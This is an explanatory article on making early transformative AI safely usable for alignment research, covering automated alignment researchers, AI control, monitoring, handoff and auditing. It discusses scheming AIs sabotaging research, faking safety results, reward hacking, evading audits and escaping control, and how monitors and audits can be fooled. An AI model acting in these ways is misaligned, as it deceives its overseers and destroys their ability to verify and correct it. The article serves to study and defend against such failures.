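# Safely usable early transformative AI as an intermediate goal of alignment research

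## What "safely usable" means and why it became a goal

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend. Alignment researchers worry most about superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Some think that, if powerful AI arrives soon, alignment work should first aim to make early transformative AI *safely usable*. Early transformative AI means the first systems that can greatly speed up research, which would be roughly as capable as human experts and well short of superintelligence. Such a system is safely usable if it can do important work without a serious chance of causing catastrophe, and if people can rely on that work. Researchers could then use it to work on aligning superintelligence, or to gain time.

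### The problem and the shortage of time

Developers shape today's language models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the kind they preferred. The method needs judges who can tell good answers from bad. People will not reliably do that for systems much smarter than themselves, and OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) gave this as the reason the company's own techniques would not scale to superintelligence.

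The other problem is testing, since developers can't safely give a superintelligence a real chance to seize power to see whether it would refuse. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls this "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers have to train and test the AI in situations where failure does little harm, and it must then behave correctly the first time failure would be irreversible. Carlsmith doesn't think this is hopeless in itself, since engineers sometimes get difficult things right the first time it matters, as with the Moon landing. But it is much harder when engineers can't see how the AI reaches its decisions, and harder still if the AI is trying to mislead them.

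As of January 2026, Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, considered the alignment problem unsolved. He wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that the field was still working "on easy mode", because people could read and understand what models at the time produced.

People who hold *short timelines* expect AI able to replace top AI researchers within a few years, though forecasts differ a good deal. On that view, there is little time left to solve alignment, and human researchers are slow and few, as Carlsmith points out in a 2025 essay on automating alignment research. AI may also soon do much of the work of making AI more powerful. If safety research still depends on people at that point, it will fall behind unless the problem turns out to be easy or developers hold back.

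Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at Anthropic, came to a similar view in the company's *Putting up Bumpers*, also from 2025. Bowman would like the field to understand alignment the way aerospace engineers understand aircraft, but expects it to know about as much as machine-learning engineers know now, and so not to be very confident in what it is doing. A definitive solution could take many years. Bowman argued that developers cannot count on being able to wait that long before using human-level systems, because they face competition and the most advanced AI is lightly regulated.

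### Leike's minimum viable product

Leike had proposed a way around this in 2022, while working on alignment at OpenAI. His term, *alignment MVP*, comes from software, where a minimum viable product (MVP) is the simplest version of a product that does its job. Carlsmith describes an alignment MVP as an AI just aligned and capable enough to do alignment research at the level of top human experts. Leike defined it more loosely, as a sufficiently aligned system that speeds up the research needed to align more capable ones.

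The argument starts from the premise that humanity can solve only a small share of all problems, and that a once-and-for-all solution to alignment may lie outside that share. AI progress enlarges the share, so Leike suggested that researchers build an AI system to help them find the solution, instead of asking whether they could find it unaided. The system would be worth having even if it were no cleverer than the best human experts, because it could work faster than they do and try many ideas in parallel. In 2022 the field had more promising projects than people to pursue them. With an automated researcher, an organisation could get more alignment research done by spending money on computing power.

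Why would this take less than full alignment? Leike gave several reasons:

- Judging an idea is often easier than having it. If people can recognise a good alignment proposal when they see one, perhaps with help from an AI they trust, they can pick the best out of a hundred machine-made proposals, or out of a million, and they can train the machine on their judgments using methods that already exist.
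- Alignment research needs no open internet connection and little contact with the outside world, so developers could give the system far less freedom than a general-purpose assistant has.
- The system does not have to reveal everything it knows. It only has to say something helpful often enough.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about judging. Leike acknowledged that people may be unable to tell a sound alignment proposal from one that is merely plausible, but replied that in that case they could not safely adopt proposals from human researchers either. This reply is fair but overlooks quantity, since a field that misjudges a few dozen human proposals a year is in less trouble than one that misjudges thousands of machine-made ones and builds on them the same week.

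Getting from the MVP to superintelligence relies on *bootstrapping*, in which each generation of AI, starting with the first automated researcher, helps align and assess a somewhat more capable successor. This means nobody has to align a superintelligence using only what is known today.

Leike also named the main drawback, which is that a system very similar to an alignment MVP might speed up AI progress more than it speeds up alignment. Much of the daily work of empirical alignment research (writing code, running experiments, reading results) resembles ordinary machine-learning research, so an AI that can do one can probably do the other. Leike expected machine-learning research to be automated anyway once models were capable enough, and concluded that work on an alignment MVP would not change the overall pace.

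If that is right, alignment researchers would not be to blame for the acceleration. They could still lose the race. Suppose that at today's speed alignment needs $A$ more years of work and superintelligence is $C$ years away, and that AI multiplies the speed of alignment research by $a$ and of capabilities research, the work of making AI more powerful, by $c$. Alignment finishes first only if

$$\frac{A}{a} < \frac{C}{c}, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad \frac{a}{c} > \frac{A}{C}.$$

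Suppose, for illustration, that alignment would take twenty years and superintelligence ten. An AI that speeds up both tenfold would leave alignment two years away and superintelligence one. Superintelligence would still come first, and governments would have a tenth of the time to react. For alignment to come first, AI would have to speed up alignment research more than twice as much as capabilities research. This calculation is crude because it treats alignment as a fixed amount of work and assumes that the automated work is sound, but it shows why speeding up alignment research is not enough by itself.

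### OpenAI's attempt

OpenAI adopted the idea as company policy in July 2023, when it announced a team called Superalignment, led by Leike and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The team's goal was to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", then use vast amounts of computing power to scale up its work and align superintelligence step by step. OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured so far. The team planned to find a training method that works on tasks people struggle to judge, check the resulting model for bad behaviour and for warning signs in its internal workings, and then deliberately train misaligned models to see whether those checks would catch them. To succeed, OpenAI said, it would have to convince the wider machine-learning and safety community, with evidence and argument, that it had solved the problem.

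The team lasted less than a year. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned, and OpenAI disbanded the group of about 25 people and moved the remaining members to other work. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team, who said that it never received anything close to the promised share and that OpenAI's leadership routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. One of them said that OpenAI had never settled how to count the 20%, so it could have meant an even share each year or almost nothing until the fourth year. These sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions, but their account agrees with Leike's public statements on leaving that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had taken second place to products.

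The team published research, including a December 2023 paper on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, but it had neither the time nor the resources to find out whether an automated alignment researcher would work. Its history provides evidence about how firmly a company will hold to a costly safety promise, but little about the technical idea.

After the team ended, Leike, by then at Anthropic, restated the goal in *Alignment is not solved* as building a model that is as good as human experts at alignment research and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. He thought such a model was "in sight". Anthropic's Claude was already writing almost all of the alignment team's research code and doing most of the reading of transcripts, the records of what other models had done. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026)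 reports that frontier developers now use AI to automate major parts of safety and oversight internally, and warns that the people in charge may struggle to understand and verify the result. Developers have begun to rely on AI for this work before anyone has established that it is safely usable.

### Safe but useless, useful but unsafe

A model can be safe without being usable. A developer might distrust its best model so much that it lets the model answer only yes or no, and only to questions whose answers the staff already know. The model would do no harm, but it would also produce no research, so the developer would still rely on slow human researchers while facing a less scrupulous rival.

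Suppose a model with no ill intent runs a thousand experiments on a method for detecting deception in AI systems. The write-ups are clear and most of the findings hold, but a small mistake in the analysis code, repeated in every experiment, makes the method look far more accurate than it is. Nobody has time to read the code, so the mistake goes unnoticed, and the developer relies on the method to clear its next, much more powerful model, which is deceptive. The research model never did anything an observer would call dangerous, but relying on its results was dangerous. This is why the definition requires reliable work as well as good conduct.

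A reader commenting on Leike's 2026 essay explains why such a mistake might survive. Human science corrects itself largely because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. Copies of one model, or a few closely related models, may all make the same mistake and approve it.

An ill-intentioned model can lead a developer into either kind of failure. Bowman wrote for Anthropic that if early human-level systems are inclined to sabotage research, developers will at best be badly hampered because they can't trust their best tools, and at worst will trust them anyway and miss the sabotage.

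How much a developer needs to trust an AI system depends on how much people still check its work. *Handoff*, or full deference, is the point at which people let AI systems take over nearly all safety research and strategic decisions, and it requires a great deal of trust. Carlsmith stresses that an alignment MVP does not imply handoff. People could keep supervising and evaluating an automated researcher, even one somewhat better than they are, and step in when they found a problem.

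### Assumptions about motives

Developers have several ways to make an early system safe enough to use, and these differ most in their assumptions about the AI's motives.

*Control* means safety measures meant to prevent catastrophe even if the AI is misaligned and works against them. These measures prepare for *scheming*, in which an AI covertly and strategically pursues a goal that its developers did not intend. A scheming AI doing research might sabotage its results or hold back its best ideas. *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* (2024), from the research organisation Redwood Research, sets the standard that safety measures should prevent unacceptable outcomes even when the AI deliberately tries to defeat them. Redwood thinks developers can meet that standard for early transformatively useful AI without any fundamental research breakthrough.

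The goal has to be restricted to early systems because control assumes that the AI is unable to beat the safeguards, not that its motives are good. Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* describes a "sweet spot" in which AI is capable enough to radically improve humanity's safety but not yet capable enough to disempower humanity, given the countermeasures in place. Nobody knows how long AI development will stay in that range, and the proposal depends heavily on it.

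*Monitoring* means watching an AI's actions and written reasoning to catch harmful behaviour. It does not settle what the AI's motives are, but it assumes that bad intentions leave visible traces. The monitor is often itself an AI model, and companies, outside organisations and governments already use such monitors, according to *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026). Many current models reason in ordinary language before they act, which helps. But *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper whose signatories include researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, warns that monitoring this reasoning misses some misbehaviour and that the opportunity to monitor it may be fragile.

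*Partial alignment* relies on the AI's motives, but they only need to be good enough for a stated range of tasks and level of ability. The alignment may not hold beyond those limits. The idea is appealing because, as Carlsmith points out, an AI only needs to behave well in the dangerous situations it will actually meet, not in every one imaginable. For example, a research assistant that never runs a power station need not be trustworthy with one. The difficulty is that a developer has to know where the alignment stops holding and keep the AI within that limit as its abilities grow and its uses multiply.

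In practice, developers combine these approaches, because evidence from monitoring helps them judge whether to trust an AI's motives, and control limits the damage if they judge wrongly. They also need a *safety assessment*, which uses many pieces of evidence to estimate how likely a new AI is to be dangerous overall. Bowman's plan would rely on evidence from many largely independent ways of catching misalignment rather than on highly confident proofs of safety, in the expectation that no roughly human-level system could evade every method.

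### Research and time

An intermediate goal is worth pursuing only if reaching it makes the final goal easier to reach. Carlsmith calls such goals waystations. The examples include an automated alignment researcher and AI labour that helps make a global pause possible, for instance by evaluating risks or helping states negotiate and enforce an agreement. These examples suggest two tests for safely usable early transformative AI.

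The *research test* is whether the milestone gives trustworthy automated alignment research. In the inequality above, that means a large value of $a$ that survives scrutiny, since flawed papers add nothing to it, however many there are. The *time test* is whether the milestone gives researchers more time, by slowing or temporarily stopping capabilities research. This depends largely on a developer's *lead time*, which is how long it could stop advancing before a rival overtook it. A developer with a year's lead can use some of it for safety, but one with a month's lead has little time to use unless its AI helps to produce an agreement or evidence of danger that persuades its rivals to stop as well.

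An AI could pass either test and fail the other. It might produce excellent research only a few weeks before a competitor builds superintelligence, too late for anyone to apply it. Another AI might do theoretical work that nobody can check, yet build a demonstration of danger clear enough that governments act on it. Carlsmith thinks automated research is useful for generating such evidence even where it cannot solve the alignment problem, but doubts how far AI labour alone can bring about a pause. If humanity could in principle stop now and lacks only the political will, more capable AI assistants may not create that will.

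## The case for stopping short of a full solution

Josh Clymer, an AI safety researcher, argued in February 2025 that the intermediate goal of safety researchers should be to replace themselves safely with AI. Once AI agents can do the research at least as well and as safely as the people they replace, he argued, human technical researchers will have dealt with most of the risks they can do anything about. The agents would then be responsible for making superintelligence safe.

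The case for this goal has four premises:

1. Human researchers working alone are too slow to align superintelligence in time.
2. An AI at about the level of top human experts would be good enough to carry the work on.
3. Such an AI is easier to align, and easier to check, than a superintelligence.
4. Each generation of AI can do for the next what people did for the first.

If all of these hold, people need to align only one generation of AI themselves. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, examines the same plan in more detail and with more worry in *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* (2026). Greenblatt points out that without bootstrapping, people could still rely on AI for many tasks but would need another way to reach a safe end state, such as a decades-long pause.

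### How much time people have

People might well align superintelligence unaided if they had enough time. Clymer claims that they don't have enough, and the obvious objection is that they have more than the AI will. People have perhaps several years before AI takes over the research, but if capabilities then advance very quickly, an automated researcher may have only months to work out how to align superintelligence. On that view, people should spend those years on methods meant for superintelligence.

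Clymer replies that an AI working at ten times human speed does five years of human work in six months. It also has access to the systems it needs to align, while people today have to guess what those systems will be like.

This reply is weaker the less time the AI has. If it has one month instead of six, then at ten times human speed it does only ten months' worth of research, less than people could do beforehand. Speed also helps mainly with thinking and writing code, since an experiment that needs a week on a fixed number of chips still takes a week. Clymer accepts that such a fast takeoff is conceivable and that some people should prepare for it, but doesn't expect it.

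The premise that a full solution would be too slow also assumes that nobody can slow AI development, so it depends on competition and politics as much as on the difficulty of the research. Greenblatt would much prefer more time to a hurried handoff. If decades were available, he would slow AI development from the start and look into approaches that do not rely on AIs to do the research, such as whole brain emulation (running a copy of a human brain on a computer).

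### What expert-level AI could do

As with Leike's MVP, the hope depends on the AIs' speed and numbers. Greenblatt imagines thousands to hundreds of thousands of AI instances running at perhaps fifty times human speed for months, which would give each a decade or two of working time. They would not have to beat people at every skill, because their strengths could make up for their weaknesses.

Top alignment experts disagree so much that many of them must be badly wrong, so matching their judgement looks like a poor target for AIs. Greenblatt accepts that AIs with such judgement would make serious mistakes, but thinks these would mostly waste effort, perhaps making the work several times slower. With so much labour available, the AIs could pursue rival approaches at once and use evidence to settle many of the disputes. He names four prominent figures who disagree hugely and thinks the judgement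 of any of them would probably be good enough. This is a good answer to anyone who would rather leave the work to human researchers, who have the same disagreements, but it is less reassuring to someone who thinks the human researchers would fail too.

A more serious difficulty is that AI abilities are uneven. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* defines the least capable AI to which people could hand over as one that can automate both AI research and continuing technical safety work. If safety work needs conceptual research whose results are hard to verify, and AI is comparatively bad at that research, AI may speed up capabilities research enormously before it reaches this threshold. In the race between alignment and capabilities, $c$ would then become large well before $a$ did.

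Greenblatt also worries that handoff may require AI that can learn as much from little data as human experts do, because some of the most important questions come with very little data. An AI that learned this efficiently and trained on far more material than anyone meets in a lifetime could soon become very superhuman. He guesses that handoff does not need this ability, but he is not confident and has no particular solution if it does.

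Developers could narrow the gap by training early for the skills that safety work needs. They could use forecasting problems, for instance, which require careful judgement but have answers that developers can eventually score. Companies have a stronger commercial reason to automate capabilities research than safety research, so unless someone makes a deliberate effort, there may never be a system that is expert in alignment without exceeding expert level in anything dangerous.

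### Why weaker systems are an easier target

People can still judge the work of a system near their own level, so they can give it better feedback in training and catch more of its faults in tests. Greenblatt adds that less capable AIs are less likely to be schemers, easier to control, and less dangerous if stolen. He therefore recommends handing over to AIs that are only slightly above the minimum capability needed.

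He thinks there is little to gain from waiting for a smarter AI because it would finish sooner. People will need at least a few months to make any handoff safe, so it hardly matters whether the AI then works 20 or 500 times faster than they do.

A weaker AI is not always safer, however. An AI below the minimum ability for the job lacks the judgement it needs, and could do great harm while meaning well. As ability rises, the risk from poor judgement falls but the risk from scheming grows. Greenblatt expects the best level of ability to be close to the minimum, though he is unsure and thinks developers would find it hard to measure.

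Some evidence about supervision is encouraging. In *No, alignment isn't solved*, Greenblatt told Transformer that basic methods of scalable oversight, which help people supervise systems smarter than they are, had worked better than he expected, though he had a reservation about the effort put into them. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith also sees "a real shot" at automating alignment research safely. He is most optimistic about work that is easier to evaluate because people can test it by experiment or check it with formal methods, and he suggests using a great deal of it to help automate the conceptual research that can't be checked in those ways. Even then, developers would have to evaluate the conceptual work and deal with scheming.

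An early system might be easier to align than superintelligence and still be too hard to align in the time available. Developers may also waste the advantage that weaker systems give them. Greenblatt fears that companies will put off preparing for handoff while they increase capabilities, because handoff sounds more frightening than training a more powerful model. They would then have to trust a more dangerous system than they needed to.

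### From suspicion to handoff

Greenblatt describes a spectrum of trust in AI. At one end, a developer assumes that its AI may be a schemer and depends on control. Further along, the developer trusts the AI on some tasks. It might let the AI carry out a line of technical research without checking the conclusions, while people keep making the strategic decisions. At the far end, called handoff, the developer no longer has control, so a hostile AI would be disastrous.

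Greenblatt doesn't think developers can rely on distrust of their AIs indefinitely, since he expects a sufficiently capable AI to be able to beat the safeguards. Competition may force developers to extend more trust before then, because a developer that checks every decision will fall behind one that doesn't.

Clymer gives an example of how a company might hand over to AI agents without ever deciding to. Suppose the agents complete 10,000 research tasks a day, each of which would take a person four hours. That is 40,000 hours of work, or about twenty working years, every day. A human supervisor may still have to press a button to approve each new deployment, but would not know if the agents were faking safety results.

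Control has another limit even while the safeguards hold. It can stop an AI from doing something forbidden, but it can't make the AI give its best answer to a question that nobody else can answer, such as what the overall strategy for managing AI risk should be. Greenblatt therefore doubts that control alone could ever support handoff. A trusted weaker AI might supervise a stronger one, but someone would first have to align the weaker AI. In his plan, control is most useful before handoff, when it lets developers use large amounts of AI labour to prepare for it.

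### What handoff requires

Greenblatt's alignment standard is that the situation should be about as acceptable as if a group of fairly virtuous safety researchers were doing the work. The AI must not try to seize power, and both it and any successors it builds must be *corrigible*, meaning that they are honest with the people in charge, follow their orders, and let them correct the AI or shut it down. The AI has to stay this way through the equivalent of years of work with almost no human intervention, in a large population of AIs where a bad idea could spread from one to another.

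The AI must also try hard. It might put real effort into a programming task with an automatic test, then give a fluent but second-rate answer to a vague question that nobody can grade. Greenblatt expects companies to fix poor effort where customers would notice it, but they have less commercial reason to fix it on the hardest safety questions.

The AI has to be able to automate AI research and do good work on confusing conceptual problems. It also has to foresee safety problems and make sound strategic decisions with little or no feedback on earlier ones. Greenblatt calls much of this "wisdom". People could make up for some missing abilities, for example by making the strategic decisions themselves, until they became too slow to keep up.

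A reader of Clymer's argument gave an example of why a safety standard should include wisdom. Suppose a kind and well-behaved musician takes charge of a country's economy and ruins it. The musician was sincerely kind but didn't know how to run an economy. An AI could likewise pass every test of good character and still handle an unfamiliar problem disastrously.

By Clymer's standard, handoff improves safety if the AI is more trustworthy than the people it replaces and more capable at everything the task requires. The AI needn't be perfect, because people also leak secrets and make mistakes. A developer could test its ability by leaving all safety research from 2024 out of its training data and seeing whether it makes the same discoveries. To establish trust, Clymer relies mainly on ruling out deliberate deception. If an AI behaves well in tests that resemble the real job, and isn't faking,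 it would be odd for its behaviour to change suddenly when the job begins.

The relative standard is easier to meet, but Clymer does not try to estimate how safe the result would be in absolute terms. If human researchers were going to fail, a slightly better AI may also fail, and may do so sooner.

Greenblatt expects behavioural tests to help developers improve their systems without giving them much assurance. He expects the tests to be "a huge mess" if developers have only a few months. He also thinks a developer with almost no time left might reasonably hand over to an AI that was probably scheming, as a last resort. So a sensible developer's decision to hand over does not show that its AI was safely usable, because the developer may just have run out of better options.

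### The Basin of Good Deference

To get from the first generation to superintelligence, each AI has to leave its successor at least as well aligned as itself. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave an early reason to expect this, which Jeremy Gillen quotes in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025). Christiano argued that an AI that knows only roughly what its overseers want still knows that they would like it to understand them better, and that a corrigible AI will help them improve its understanding. Developers would then only have to get the first AI close enough to aligned, because many slightly different, imperfect AIs would move towards the same good result, as a ball placed anywhere in a basin rolls to the bottom.

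Greenblatt extends this to a *Basin of Good Deference*. An AI is in the basin if it is aligned, wise and competent enough to ensure its successors are more so and to avoid catastrophe along the way. Corrigibility alone is not enough, because an obedient but foolish AI might increase capabilities too soon or mistakenly approve a dangerous successor.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the basin. Let $p$ be the chance that the first step from one generation to the next goes fatally wrong, and suppose that this risk changes by a factor $r$ at every later step. The chance of getting safely through $n$ steps is

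$$\prod_{k=0}^{n-1}\left(1 - p\,r^{k}\right).$$

Let $p$ be 5%. If the risk stays the same ($r = 1$), the chance of surviving ten steps is about 60%. If each generation halves the risk for the next, the chance is about 90%, and further steps hardly reduce it. If the risk doubles each time, the chance falls to 8% after five steps. The first step is equally safe in all three cases, so a developer that safely completes it cannot tell from that alone which case it is in.

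Greenblatt is "pretty confident" that something like the basin exists, but says it is unclear how it works or how easy it is to get into. He finds it more plausible that the basin is very hard to reach than that it doesn't exist. Staying in it means keeping each new AI aligned and wise, which might take almost no extra effort, or ten times as much effort as making the AI more capable. Greenblatt expects the extra effort to become small eventually, and thinks that AIs with a good start would need only a modest lead time. Until then, they would have to make that effort while rivals were catching up, unless they could slow those rivals down.

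Gillen thinks the picture of a basin hides the main difficulty, and compares the problem to building a new kind of cargo ship that its builders can test only on a lake. They will soon find and fix the leaks, but the ship also has to survive a mid-ocean storm after ten years of wear. The lake has no such storms, so the builders need a theory of how the ocean differs from it. Alignment researchers have no comparable theory of how an AI will change after years of learning and thinking about its own goals. They can train away each fault they see, but this may only teach the AI to pass the test. A corrigible AI would be willing to help, but it too could often only guess at its future faults.

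Some readers thought Gillen had left out a middle case, in which the AI notices itself starting to change and warns people. One compared such a change to losing religious faith, which often happens in stages. Gillen agreed that some changes might be gradual enough to catch, but expected many to be sudden or too messy.

Clymer's answer to the gap between test conditions and real use is to increase AI capability in small steps. If each AI is only a little more capable than the one that tested it, the tests will be close to the conditions it actually meets, and its builders can correct small errors before they add up. This is an advantage over making one large jump in capability. But small steps only help with faults that appear while the builders can still fix them. They will not reveal a fault that stays hidden until the AI is powerful enough to act on it.

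### Putting up bumpers

The plan still needs a sound first generation. Bowman's proposal for Anthropic is a way to get one by trial and error. The name comes from the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutters. A developer would go through these steps:

1. **Train.** Take a model that has learned from a large body of general data, and fine-tune it into a helpful, harmless and honest agent using existing methods.
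2. **Audit.** At several points in the fine-tuning, look for misalignment in many different ways at once, including by studying the model's internal workings and by putting it in situations designed to bring out bad behaviour.
3. **Find the cause.** If there is a warning sign, search the training data and logs, compare earlier versions of the model, and run small experiments until the likely cause is clear.
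4. **Rewind.** Go back to a version from before the problem arose, change the training, and continue from there.
5. **Repeat.** Stop when the audits find no more warning signs. If attempts keep failing in the same way, change the plan and explain as clearly as possible why alignment looks so difficult.
6. **Release and watch.** Start using the model in earnest, keep monitoring it, and return to the search for causes if a serious warning sign appears.

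Anthropic faced a small version of this with Claude 3.7, when tests on partly trained versions found signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task. Anthropic adjusted the fine-tuning, which reduced the problem but did not eliminate it, then released the model because it judged the model worth releasing overall. This shows that developers can find and partly correct a fault, but also that they may stop while warning signs remain.

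Bowman is betting that the process will usually end after fairly few rounds, and that a model that comes through it is very likely to be aligned. To support this, he wrote in 2025 that thorough testing before release could have caught essentially all the naturally occurring misalignment developers had seen. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because nobody would have known about a case that had escaped every test. Bowman also wants researchers to build misaligned models deliberately and see whether the full set of audits catches them. If the audits miss one, they need improving, but catching them all is only indirect evidence of safety, because researchers can try only a small part of the range of possible misaligned models.

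Bowman expects both parts of the bet to become doubtful once AI is substantially superhuman, because existing training methods may then stop working and models may evade the audits in ways no person would have thought of. He hopes that developers will by then have automated researchers to help them, so his proposal, too, eventually depends on bootstrapping.

### What a passed audit is worth

A passed audit should reassure a developer less if its training often produces misaligned models. Suppose an audit catches 80% of misaligned models and never rejects a sound one. If 20 out of 100 training attempts produce misaligned models, the audit catches 16 and lets 4 through along with the 80 sound ones, so about 5% of the models that pass are misaligned (4 out of 84). If 80 of the 100 are misaligned, the audit lets 16 of them through with only 20 sound ones, so about 44% of the models that pass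 are misaligned (16 out of 36).

In general, if a share $m$ of attempts is misaligned and the audit catches a share $d$ of those, then

$$P(\text{misaligned} \mid \text{passes}) = \frac{m(1-d)}{m(1-d) + (1-m)}.$$

The table gives this probability for several kinds of audit. All the figures are illustrative.

| What the model has passed | If 20% of attempts are misaligned | If 80% of attempts are misaligned |
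|---|---|---|
| One audit that catches 80% | 5% | 44% |
| Two such audits, fully independent | 1% | 14% |
| Six such audits, fully independent | under 0.01% | 0.03% |
| Any number of audits, if a tenth of misaligned models can evade them all | at least 2% | at least 29% |
| One audit that has worn down and catches only 40% | 13% | 71% |

Bowman wants about half a dozen audits because six mediocre ones can do better than one good one. This works only if the audits tend to miss different models. If even a tenth of misaligned models can pass every audit of these kinds, adding more of them will never bring the risk below the figures in the fourth row.

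The last row shows the effect of repeated attempts. Matt MacDermott's *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* (2025) compares using a test to select models with using it to train them. In its example, 90% of training ideas produce a misaligned model, and the test is right 90% of the time for both aligned and misaligned models. If a developer tries ideas at random and keeps the first model that passes, there is a 50% chance that it is aligned. If the developer instead trains a model directly to pass the test, the chance is probably only about 10%, the same as with no test, because the training turns misalignment that the test can detect into misalignment that it can't.

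Bowman's process is somewhere between these. The developer uses the audit results to decide what to change before the next attempt, but does not train the model to pass the audits. Bowman accepts that every round puts some selection pressure on the audits, so the model that finally passes may be one that is good at evading them. He thinks a full set of excellent audits might stay reliable through thousands of rounds, while a set of only two or three could, with bad luck, become unreliable after a handful.

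One remedy is to hold some tests back until the end. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, points out that developers already train on many measures related to alignment, and that the measures they leave out determine how well they can assess alignment afterwards. But the more useful a test is for improving the model, the more tempted developers are to use it early.

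Repeated failures also make it more likely that a model that eventually passes is misaligned, even if the audit remains equally effective. One reader objected that MacDermott's example treats the training ideas' chances of success as independent, when they may succeed or fail together because alignment is either fairly easy or very hard. Suppose a developer thinks it equally likely that 20% or 80% of its attempts are misaligned, and uses the single audit that catches 80% of misaligned models. If its first model passes, the chance that this model is misaligned is about 17%. If three models fail and the fourth passes, the chance is about 43%, because three failures make it almost certain that the misalignment rate is 80%. A safety assessment should therefore describe the model that passed and report how many attempts failed before it. For the same reason, a developer that keeps failing should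 change its plan, as Bowman says, even though it will be tempted to try again.

### What argument alone can establish

Argument can establish that safely usable early transformative AI is a goal worth pursuing. Developers will build and use roughly human-level systems before they build superintelligence, unless they stop first or AI advances so fast that it skips that stage. Someone will have to make those systems safely usable, whatever the plan for superintelligence. This holds even if there is no Basin of Good Deference.

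The case for leaving the rest of the problem to the AI needs much more support. It depends on four questions that only evidence can settle: how often training produces a misaligned model, whether different audits miss the same misaligned models, whether AI will become good at alignment research before it makes capabilities research dangerously fast, and whether errors will shrink from one generation to the next. If the answers are favourable, the plan looks much safer than trying to align superintelligence directly, but if they are not, a developer could follow every step correctly and still hand over to an AI that is nearly as likely to be misaligned as not.

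## Objections to the choice of target

Even if safety researchers made every early transformative AI harmless, superintelligence could still cause an existential catastrophe. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thinks something like this is the most likely way for AI development to end in disaster. In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (January 2025), he argued that control research addresses only a small part of the danger.

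### Wentworth's two-stage model

Wentworth simplifies the future of AI to two stages, early transformative AI and then superintelligence. In his account, superintelligence will very probably kill or permanently disempower humanity unless someone solves hard technical problems before it is built. Nobody knows how to solve these problems yet, and control researchers hope that early AI will solve them.

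Wentworth describes control research as dealing only with deliberate scheming, and only in early systems. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research and is a leading proponent of control, defends this focus by arguing that scheming is the main plausible way for the first extremely useful AIs to cause a catastrophe. Wentworth replies that most of the risk to human life doesn't come from those AIs. He hears many researchers put the chance of doom between 2% and 20% because that is how likely they think early AI is to scheme successfully, and he finds that range sensible for early scheming alone.

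In the story Wentworth considers most typical, a company's alignment team asks its early AI how to align superintelligence. The AI produces what he calls "slop", work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. The team can't test the answer on a real superintelligence without risking everyone's lives, and it has experience only with weaker systems. It decides that the problem is solved. The company applies the false solution, lets the AI improve itself, and discovers the mistake too late, if ever, even though nobody lied and the AI never tried to harm anyone.

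Wentworth lists several variants. Some are failures of the company, which might never ask its alignment team for help, might want the team only for show, or might use a simplified version of the team's solution that doesn't work. Others are failures of the research. The AI might flatter the team with clever arguments that the team's favourite ideas will succeed. Or someone might examine the AI and correctly conclude that it isn't scheming, but its answers could still be wrong.

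One commenter objected that technical research can't fix reckless leadership. The commenter added that the other failures threaten every kind of safety research, so Wentworth had no reason to single out control. Wentworth replied that a deep technical understanding makes good conduct easier. In a mature field such as electrical engineering, regulators can base rules on the field's models, companies can coordinate around them, and average researchers are less likely to fool themselves. He agreed that some other kinds of safety research share control's weakness.

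An AI that produces slop isn't safely usable, because people can't rely on its work. Wentworth's objection is therefore strong against anyone who would stop once the AI was under control, but much weaker against the full goal of safely usable AI, which already includes solving the problem he cares about most. He would still doubt that anyone knows how to reach that goal.

### Learning from early systems

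Wentworth also doubts that control research is worth doing for what it teaches people about superintelligence. He notes that control researchers themselves mostly don't expect their methods to carry over to superintelligence, and he thinks most current alignment methods could fail after much smaller changes in AI.

His example is a system whose written reasoning is so long that it resembles the records of a whole simulated society. No person could read more than a small fraction of it, and summarising it accurately would be a hard research problem. Some part of the society would probably be discussing deception even if the system as a whole were well aligned. The parts' writing might also have little to do with the whole system's behaviour, much as a charity can talk constantly about reducing poverty and have quite different effects.

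Wentworth thinks that adding more stages between early AI and superintelligence doesn't remove the difficulty. The last generation before superintelligence has to solve the alignment problem for superintelligence, the generation before that has to make sure that it does, and so on back to people, who have to start a chain of AIs that each do this work properly. One commenter thought this asked too much of the early systems, because they only need to build successors at least as trustworthy as humans, which is notably easier than solving alignment for superintelligence outright. This is the bootstrapping argument again, and it helps only if errors shrink along the chain.

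### The case for working on scheming anyway

Shlegeris replied in the comments on Wentworth's essay that it described control's main limitations reasonably well, but was a very unconvincing argument for giving control less than, say, 20% of all safety research effort. He thinks that preventing early AIs from escaping or massively sabotaging research is "quite robustly good". An escaped AI might, for example, push developers into building an uncontrollable superintelligence that they would otherwise have avoided. Shlegeris also counts getting useful research out of a scheming AI as part of control, but said researchers had mostly studied how to prevent sudden catastrophes because that problem was simpler. He admitted that he had never justified a numerical estimate of control's importance in detail.

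About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had found their real disagreement without debating it. He expects scheming by early AI to be unlikely, or easier to fix than other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite.

Wentworth gave several reasons why scheming might not be the main obstacle, any one of which might be enough. The AIs that matter most may arrive before there are huge numbers of genius-level systems. Reading an AI's reasoning may still work well enough at that stage. The AIs may not scheme by default, or their schemes may fail because they don't fully cooperate with one another. Or the future may be so strange that the whole picture is wrong. He added that if scheming and slop both stayed at roughly their current levels, slop would be by far the bigger obstacle.

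These reasons make successful scheming less likely, but they don't establish how much less. Shlegeris also pointed out that slop is probably much harder to fix if the AIs are scheming.

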